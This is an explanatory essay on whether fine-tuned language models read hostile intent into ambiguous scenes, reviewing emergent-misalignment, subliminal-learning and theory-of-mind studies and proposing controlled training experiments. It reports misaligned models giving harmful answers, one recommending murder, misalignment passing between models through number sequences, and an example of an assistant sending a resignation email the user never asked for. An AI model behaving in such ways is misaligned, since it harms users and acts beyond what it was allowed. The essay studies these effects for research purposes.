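A model with a consistently malicious character should also describe itself as malicious. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested this with six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. Each copy was given descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and had to choose which one it resembled more.

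The copies trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the badly behaved system 96% to 100% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet all six gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each question, 97% of the answers from the copy trained on bad security advice were harmful, as were 92% from the copy trained on bad legal advice. A similar split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B.

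*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) also found that models' self-descriptions depend on their training data. On a scale from 0 to 1 (fully misaligned), models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions rated themselves 0.90, and models trained on insecure code rated themselves 0.23. Researchers studying hostile attribution therefore cannot use a model's self-description to decide whether the model has a hostile persona.

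Weckauff and colleagues also had the six copies rate the harmfulness of each other's answers from 1 to 5, which is the closest this research comes to testing how the models judge others. Compared with an independent judge model, all six rated harmless answers as more harmful and harmful answers as less harmful. The copy trained on financial advice overrated the most harmless answers especially strongly, by about two points.

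The overall pattern does not fit a hostile bias, although that last figure looks like one. A hostile judge should give higher ratings throughout, whereas these models' ratings were too high at the low end of the scale and too low at the high end. In signal detection terms, this resembles a loss of sensitivity more than a lower threshold. Weckauff and colleagues caution that it may only be regression to the mean, in which imprecise ratings tend to be less extreme than the scores they are compared with. An answer scored 1, for example, can only be rated accurately or too high. The six raters also did not include the original Qwen, so there is no baseline for normal errors. Finally, harmfulness is different from hostile intent, since an answer can be dangerous without anyone meaning harm.

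### Threat words without a judgement of intent

The best-known early example of a model trained on disturbing text shows almost entirely a change in vocabulary. In 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented Norman, an image-captioning program they had trained on captions from an internet forum about death. Shown Rorschach inkblots, it described violent deaths where an ordinary captioning program described birds or flowers.

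To avoid using pictures of real deaths, the researchers paired the captions with randomly generated inkblots, so the inkblots contained no information about which death to describe. Norman could learn only the typical language of the captions, which it repeated when shown new inkblots. It showed that training data matter, but its answers were not interpretations of ambiguous evidence.

Sentence completions about social groups have a similar weakness, because they measure how a model writes about its own side and the other side. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers generated 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" from each of 56 models. Many chat models could not continue such a short fragment, so the researchers first gave them a sentence from a collection of web text. They also examined models fine-tuned on partisan text.

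After partisan fine-tuning, a model might write "They are a disgrace" or "They are lying to hurt us". Both are hostile, but only the second attributes a motive, and neither interprets a particular act. A model could write more of both because it predicts malice from the other party, because it associates "they" with abuse, or because it is imitating a partisan. The completions can't show which explanation is right, because the model was given no evidence about intent. A better test would describe a councillor who leaves a rival's name off an invitation, and vary the councillor's party and whether a software fault caused the omission.

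Vetter and colleagues tested more directly whether dark language is enough to make a model malicious. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found many stories about villains, domination and abuse. They then fine-tuned three models on such documents, after removing web clutter and adding a matching question to each. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. GPT-4o mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, up to 10.4% of a model's answers were misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. When the model that reached 10.4% was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers inspired by random documents, 4.0% of its answers were misaligned.

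Stories about villains seem to have done little to make these models act like villains, even though such stories probably contain many threat words. The human-written documents also made the models less able to answer coherently, which could have hidden an effect. Still, the result suggests that a model learns more from examples of how an assistant answers than from dark subject matter alone. Vetter and colleagues tested only the models' own misalignment, so it is unknown whether the villain stories made the models more suspicious of other people.

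### Hostility passed on through numbers

Removing threat words from training data may not prevent hostile behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) began with a "teacher" model that had a trait such as a fondness for owls or broad misalignment. They used the teacher to generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student acquired the teacher's trait, although the data contained no words.

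Some numbers, such as 666, have negative associations. The researchers filtered such numbers out, but students of misaligned teachers still produced harmful answers, according to a summary by Nature Asia. One answer recommended murder, and Hughes used it as the headline of a news report, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues explain that the transfer occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. If the number sequences carried a hidden hostile meaning that any model could read, a student with a different base model should have learned it too. More likely, learning to imitate a near-identical teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which also transfers the trait. Nature Asia notes that the exact mechanism remains unclear, and the researchers say that most of the traits they chose were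 simple.

This result weakens one form of the word-association explanation, that a model becomes hostile only through training text containing threat words or words linked to them, because the students' training text contained neither. A hostile model's answers could still depend on word associations. The teacher's associations are stored in its parameters too, so the student could have inherited a readiness to write "murder" or to react to the word "kill". Deciding whether the student inherited a vocabulary, a persona or a way of judging people would require the same controlled scenes as for any other hostile model. The student would be particularly useful to test because its training text had no scenes or accusations to copy.

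### Training sets that would separate the explanations

The controls for scenes and answers show what a hostile model's judgements depend on. To find out which part of the training caused them, researchers also need to vary the training text. They could fine-tune five copies of one parent model on sets of short questions and answers, such as these answers to "Why did the team miss the train?":

- **Malicious actors, no threat words:** "Owen gave them the wrong time because he wanted them to be late."
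- **Threat words, no malicious actors:** "A storm killed the power, and the station clock died."
- **Both:** "Owen sabotaged them with the wrong time because he wanted to kill their chances."
- **Neutral text:** "The station clock was ten minutes slow."
- **A hostile speaker who never judges others:** "The station clock was slow. I hope you miss yours, and I would gladly see to it."

The question contains no evidence of malice, so the answers that blame Owen train the model to infer malice from very little evidence. The hostile speaker is unpleasant to the user but gives the same harmless explanation as the neutral text.

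After training, the researchers would test each copy on unclear scenes with and without threat words, using "He meant it" and "He did not mean it" as the answers. They would also collect written explanations and ask about matters other than intent. The table gives the change from the parent model that each explanation predicts:

| Training set | Hostile attribution | Threat words in a scene trigger the answer | Changed answer vocabulary | Hostile persona | General negativity |
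|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors, no threat words | More hostile choices in all unclear scenes | No change | No change | Little change | More hostile choices and gloomier answers on other subjects |
| Threat words, no malicious actors | No change | No change, or fewer hostile choices | More threat words in explanations, same choices | No change | Little change |
| Both | More hostile choices in all unclear scenes | More hostile choices only in scenes with threat words | More threat words in explanations, same choices | Little change | More hostile choices and gloomier answers on other subjects |
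| Neutral text | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Hostile speaker | No change | No change | No change | More hostile choices, and insults in unrelated tasks | Gloomier answers on other subjects, perhaps more hostile choices |

Under the trigger explanation, training on threat words without malicious actors may reduce hostile choices, because the model would learn to associate "killed" with storms and broken clocks. A threat word can trigger a hostile answer only if training pairs the two, as the refusal experiments paired refusals with words such as "kill". Changing the answer vocabulary does not affect the choices, because neither of the two answers contains a threat word.

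The copy trained as a hostile speaker is the clearest test of the persona explanation. Its examples contain no blame, so if it begins to read malice into other people's acts, it must have gone beyond what it was trained on. If only the copies trained on malicious actors do this, they probably learned it from the accusations in their examples. A persona may still play a part in those copies, because someone who blames Owen without evidence could be a distrustful character. If that character were otherwise polite, it would be hard to distinguish from hostile attribution.

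The first four sets combine two factors, malicious actors and threat words, so researchers can also calculate whether the two together do more than their separate effects would predict. With *L* as the log-odds of a hostile choice after each kind of training, the extra effect is

I = L(both) − L(malicious actors) − L(threat words) + L(neutral)

Suppose that, on unclear scenes with threat words, the hostile rate is 20% after neutral training or training on either factor alone, but 65% after training on both. Then *I* is 2.0, which suggests the model learned a trigger from the pairing. If the rate is instead 50% after the two kinds of training with malicious actors and 20% after the other two, *I* is 0, and the accusations account for the whole rise.

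The neutral answers are harmless explanations, so training on them may make a model more charitable than its parent, as the healthy training may have done to Milano and Marocco's Llama. Researchers would therefore need to compare the other copies with both the parent and the neutral copy. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used matched controls for 12 of their 13 harmful training sets, keeping the questions and replacing the harmful answers with good ones. The controls produced almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the harmful answers caused the misalignment in the other models. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, but not the tendency to read hostile intent into other people's acts.

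All five sets should have the same number of examples, the same format and answers of similar length, because Li and colleagues found that format alone could halve the effect. One model should write all five so that they do not differ in style. That model should be unrelated to the parent because, judging by the number experiments, a hostile copy of the parent could pass on its hostility through the neutral set, even if the sentences about station clocks were harmless.

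## What either answer would show about a model's social cognition

Even if researchers ran the experiment with five training sets and found clear evidence of hostile attribution or of a word trigger, they would still have to decide what the result meant for the model's social cognition, its ability to make sense of people. Psychologists call the core of that ability theory of mind, which means working out what others believe, want and intend, and using this to explain or predict what they do.

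### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that a fine-tuned model gives more hostile answers to ambiguous scenes than the original model does. Milano and Marocco came close to showing this with their paranoid models, but they compared them with a copy trained to be healthy, not with the original. More hostile answers matter to anyone who has to read them, but they don't help us choose between the explanations considered so far, because all of them predict this result.

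A stronger claim is that the model's judgements follow the evidence of intent, but with a shifted threshold for judging an act hostile. Testing this requires scenes of clear malice and clear accidents as well as ambiguous ones, along with reversed questions and controls for wording. No published study of a hostile model includes all of these.

The strongest claim is that the model represents what the other person intended and that this representation causes its answer. Supporting it requires both a probe that passes the wording controls and steering that changes the answer. The steering should also be specific. Altering what the model represents about Priya's motive for letting the door close should change its answers about Priya, but not its answers about Sam or about how hard the door hit him. Wu and Shi's steering of an ordinary assistant was not this specific, because it shifted several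 motives at once.

### From biased answers to reading minds

It is tempting to go straight from a hostile tilt to a capacity for reading minds, since nobody can misread intentions without reading them. Written out, the argument is longer:

1. After hostile fine-tuning, the model answers more often than its parent that people in ambiguous scenes meant harm.
2. Its answers depend on the evidence about intent.
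3. They could depend on that evidence only if the model inferred what the person knew or wanted.
4. A model that makes such inferences has a theory of mind.

Counting answers is enough to establish a hostile tilt, but the tilt alone doesn't show anything further. A program that printed "on purpose" after every question would have an extreme hostile tilt and no grasp of anyone's intentions. The controlled scenes can test the second premise. Even if a model passes, it remains open whether it could have done so without inferring a mental state, and whether success on these scenes reflects a general capacity. Researchers have debated both questions for several years, mostly in relation to a different test.

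### Small alterations and Clever Hans

In the classic false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally's belief is outdated will expect her to look in the basket. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report that Michal Kosinski gave 11 models tasks of this type. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma of whether to accept the tests and credit models with theory of mind, or deny that models understand minds and reconsider the tests.

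Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small changes to the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these stories, in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, the person will expect chocolate. Ullman made it transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. Shapira and colleagues found similar failures and asked whether models were like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its questioners.

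These failures are good evidence that the old models relied partly on familiar story patterns, but weaker evidence that they had no theory of mind. A model can also get the popcorn story wrong by overlooking that people can see through something transparent. People make such mistakes too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations.

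Newer models do better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) used new stories, written on Ullman's principles, that models could not have memorised. Models that reason before answering handled most of the changes but did badly on two. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. The difficulty is apparently that a flower left on top of something is in plain view. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues interpret the overall improvement as models finding the right answer more reliably, not as a new form of reasoning about minds.

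Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. In their example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal recognises its reflection. The test could still be valid for animals, because they are not programmed this way. Similarly, a hostility questionnaire could measure the attribution of hostile intent in people and something else in a model.

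### Caution and inability in the faux pas test

Hostile attribution concerns offence and blame, so the closest part of this debate is Strachan and colleagues' work on faux pas. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B a range of tests in 2023, and GPT-4 equalled or beat people on most of them. It did worse than people on a set of stories in which somebody gives offence by accident. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The models were asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer was no. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear, while LLaMA2 did better than people on these stories.

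Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's poor score. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might see several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might find the right answer but not commit to it. When they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it got every story right, which points to caution rather than inability.

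LLaMA2's success was less impressive than it looked, because the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know, and a model could get full marks by always assuming ignorance. The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, where the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that the speaker did not know, or neither. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers to all three. LLaMA2 did not distinguish the stories that implied knowledge from the neutral ones.

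LLaMA2 tended to attribute offence to ignorance, the charitable counterpart of attributing it to malice. This shows that a model can consistently lean towards one interpretation while making limited use of the evidence.

GPT-4's caution also raises the possibility that a parent model already favours malice as the explanation of a scene but answers that nobody can tell. Training on blunt accusations could then remove the caution without changing the underlying judgement. A study of hostile fine-tuning would have to rule this out, and could do so by asking the parent and fine-tuned models which explanation is more likely, without offering "unclear" as an answer. If the difference between them disappeared, fine-tuning would have changed how readily the model commits to an answer, not its threshold for malice.

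### What happens inside a model that passes

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for the mechanism that lets language models answer false-belief questions correctly, mainly in Qwen2.5 14B. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They copied a head's output from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed.

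The study used three kinds of problem with the same structure. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue but doesn't see it move to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third, a line of Python code copies a list before another line changes the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all still contain the old information after the change.

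Largely the same middle-layer heads registered this mismatch in the belief, photograph and code problems, and later heads retrieved the answer. The researchers then steered the middle-layer heads while the model answered belief questions. A direction taken from the photograph problems moved the score towards the alternative answer by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for one taken from the belief problems and 15.6 for one taken from code. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

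This is strong evidence against the idea that the model only repeats memorised stories about Sally, since Python code contains no such story. It also weakens the premise that correct answers about minds require a special ability to represent minds, because much the same mechanism handles photographs, which have no beliefs. But the model could still use this mechanism to work out what Alice believes, even if it also uses it for other things. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other parts of the model are specific to beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) locates a related mechanism and likewise takes no position on whether it amounts to belief.

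Neither result shows how models attribute malice. Sahin and colleagues did not test intentions, and they expect the same mechanism only where a task involves a mismatch between two states of affairs, which is a different question from whether someone wanted to cause harm. Researchers could still use the method to compare malice with purposes that involve no mind in the scene. For example, a sprinkler could soak the guests because its timer was set for noon or because a valve broke. If the same heads separated these two cases as well as spite from accident, the model would be using a general distinction between design and malfunction.

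The last premise, that such inferences amount to a theory of mind, needs evidence from more than one setting. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built two problems with the same logic. In one, Jason chooses between a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away, depending on which fruit he likes and what he believes each contains. In the other, a festival visitor chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. GPT-4o's predictions fitted a model of human reasoning best in both settings, but the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires barely did (0.18).

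Desires are closer to malice than beliefs are, so the low figure is a reason not to generalise from one set of hostile scenes. It comes from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may be more consistent, but their performance is still uneven. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task and found large differences in performance between them. Theory of mind may be better understood as a collection of abilities than as something a model either has or lacks.

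### A capacity that goes unused

If the controls instead showed that a hostile model only associates words, it would not follow that the model has no social cognition. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies an old distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and an anxious student can fail despite knowing it. Researchers usually apply the distinction to language models only to discount their successes.

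There is good evidence that models can infer a mental state and then not use it. *SimpleToM* (2024) asks what a character knows, what the character will do next and whether the action was reasonable. Models as recent as GPT-5 did very well on the question about knowledge and much worse on the other two. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures the difference as

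Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

where explicit questions ask for the mental state and applied questions require the model to use it. A small gap is ambiguous, because a model may be good at both or bad at both. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same problem in a game where two players do best by taking turns at getting their way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but did not follow it in play.

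An example from de Haan and colleagues comes closer to word association. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, with its reasoning turned off, answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the toys and written the label himself. The words on the label seem to have determined the first answer, although the model could work out what Jake knew.

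A hostile model might call the missing invitation to a talk on killer cells deliberate because of the word "killer", yet still answer correctly, when asked directly, that the colleague knew nothing of the software fault. Researchers could test this by asking what the colleague knew and wanted before asking whether the omission was deliberate. If the threat word then lost its influence, the model would have had the ability to work out what the colleague knew and wanted, but not used it. Zelli and colleagues found something similar in people, whose hostile readings depended on their aggressiveness only until the researchers told them to think about motives.

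Finding that a word triggered a model's answers shows only how the model reached those answers. The model may still be able to follow the scene, but that possibility is not evidence that it can. If it also fails direct questions about the scene in several wordings, the simplest explanation is that it cannot follow the scene.

### Ascribing a mind and reading one

How readily a model ascribes mental states is also separate from how well it infers them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) demonstrated this with three small assistants, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. Kim and colleagues removed from each model's internal activity the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This stops a model from refusing and so imitates the absence of safety training.

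The altered models attributed much more mind to things other than people. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology such as robots, 2.32 for natural things such as the ocean and 1.62 for animals. Ratings for humans rose by 0.74, which was only marginally significant. The models also attributed more consciousness to themselves. But their scores on three theory of mind tests did not change significantly.

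Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds without disrupting theory of mind. The first half is better supported than the second, because accuracy on one of the three theory-of-mind tests fell by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.063), so a modest effect remains possible. Removing one direction may also differ from never having trained the model for safety. Comparing Llama before and after its assistant training gave some independent support, since the direction for attributing minds came to oppose the safety direction but the direction for theory of mind did not.

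Fine-tuning could therefore change how much malice a model ascribes without changing its skill at reading people. Kim and colleagues did not test malice, so their result supports this only by analogy. It also complicates one control. If a model says that a falling branch meant to smash a car window, it may be reacting to the word "smashed", or it may have become more willing to ascribe minds to branches. Asking the model whether the branch can want anything would help distinguish these explanations.

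### Whose attitude the bias would be

Philosophers would still disagree about whether the model itself had a hostile attitude after every experiment was complete. Some credit a system with beliefs and desires if its behaviour is systematic enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups together two such views. Dispositionalism identifies attitudes with tendencies to behave in certain ways. The interpretationism of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett holds that having attitudes means behaving in a way that makes sense in light of them. On either view, a reliable shift in the model's threshold for seeing malice would strongly support attributing a hostile attitude to it, whatever mechanism produced the shift.

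These views are demanding because they concern a model's whole pattern of behaviour. A model that calls a friend's missed greeting malicious but then advises trusting that friend would be hard to interpret as suspicious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a language model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models easily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Researchers would have to show that the bias persists across different prompts and affects what the model recommends.

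Others require the right internal cause. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes representationalists as focusing on the internal representations that make up a belief. This position keeps us from being misled by the robot that passes the mirror test, and it gives probes and steering a clear purpose. But nobody has agreed which internal state would be enough. A direction that affects ratings of malice could represent a motive or a general preference for harsh verdicts, and researchers can distinguish those only by examining more behaviour.

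A third position attributes the bias to a character the model portrays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of whom is the Assistant that users talk to. On this account, it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, like those of anyone in a story, without ascribing them to the underlying model. Training on an example answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. Fine-tuning on hostile interpretations would then produce a suspicious Assistant, but the underlying model could still portray a trusting one.

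The persona account can be tested by changing the training prompts. Models trained to write insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the prompts ask for it, which Marks and colleagues explain by pointing out that following such a request is no sign of bad character. Researchers could likewise add to each hostile example a request for the most suspicious explanation imaginable. If the bias then failed to spread to ordinary questions, that would favour the persona account, although the model might have learned to give hostile answers only when asked.

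A persona can also change what a model internally represents as true, not just what it says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then used probes to test whether the models had come to represent false beliefs of the period as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of these beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the historical characters.

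The comparison is rough because the two groups of models defended different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself. Still, calling a bias a persona evidently doesn't show how much has changed inside the model. Researchers could challenge a hostile model's explanation of a missed greeting and then ask it whom to invite to dinner. An Assistant that drops the accusation at once is probably only playing a suspicious character. It is also uncertain how far the persona account applies to assistants in general, which may become less like characters as developers train them longer, according to Anthropic's *persona selection model* announcement.

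### Moderation, disputes and simulated participants

Developers can correct a biased model without settling the philosophical questions, but they need to know what causes the bias. Suppose a model that detects malicious posts flagged 20% of unclear posts before fine-tuning and flags 50% afterward, whether or not the posts contain threat words. The developers can subtract 1.39 from the log-odds of every verdict to return the rate to 20%.

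If the cause is instead a word trigger, the model might flag 65% of unclear posts with threat words and still flag 20% of those without. A constant correction cannot fix this. Subtracting 1.0 from every post's log-odds, half the difference between the two groups, would leave the model flagging 41% of the posts with threat words and only 8% of the others. It would still tend to flag harmless posts about killing time, and it would miss more malice expressed in mild words. Further training would work better, using pairs that separate words from intent, with harmless uses of "kill" and descriptions of spite in plain words.

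Wu and Shi make a similar distinction between what a model represents and what it reports. Developers may be able to correct a reporting bias by changing the question or calibrating the ratings against human judgements, but this will not repair a faulty representation. If a hostile model represents malice in an ambiguous scene, such a correction could make its ratings sound fair while that representation continued to influence its other decisions. The danger is greater if the model can act. Street gives the example of an assistant that misreads a user's frustration with their boss as a wish to resign and sends the resignation email.

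People who ask a model about a quarrel usually give only one side of it. If the model reacts to words, its advice will change when the user writes "he cost me the job" instead of "he killed my chances", so rewording the account is a simple check. If the model instead needs less evidence to infer malice, the problem is harder to notice, because the advice may be calm, consistent and polite. Removing harsh language from the answers would only make the suspicion more persuasive. In that case, asking for the other person's side, or for evidence that would count against malice, is more useful than rewording the account.

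Researchers who use models in place of human participants might tune one to reproduce the average hostility score of aggressive adolescents. The model might predict that average well whether it reads hostile intent into scenes or only associates words. But if it only associates words, it would be a poor guide to whether a treatment works, because a simulated treatment has to act on the process that produces people's answers. If the treatment teaches people to look for innocent explanations, a simulated participant that reacts only to threat words might show no benefit even though real adolescents would improve, or might appear to improve because the treatment's text is full of friendly words.
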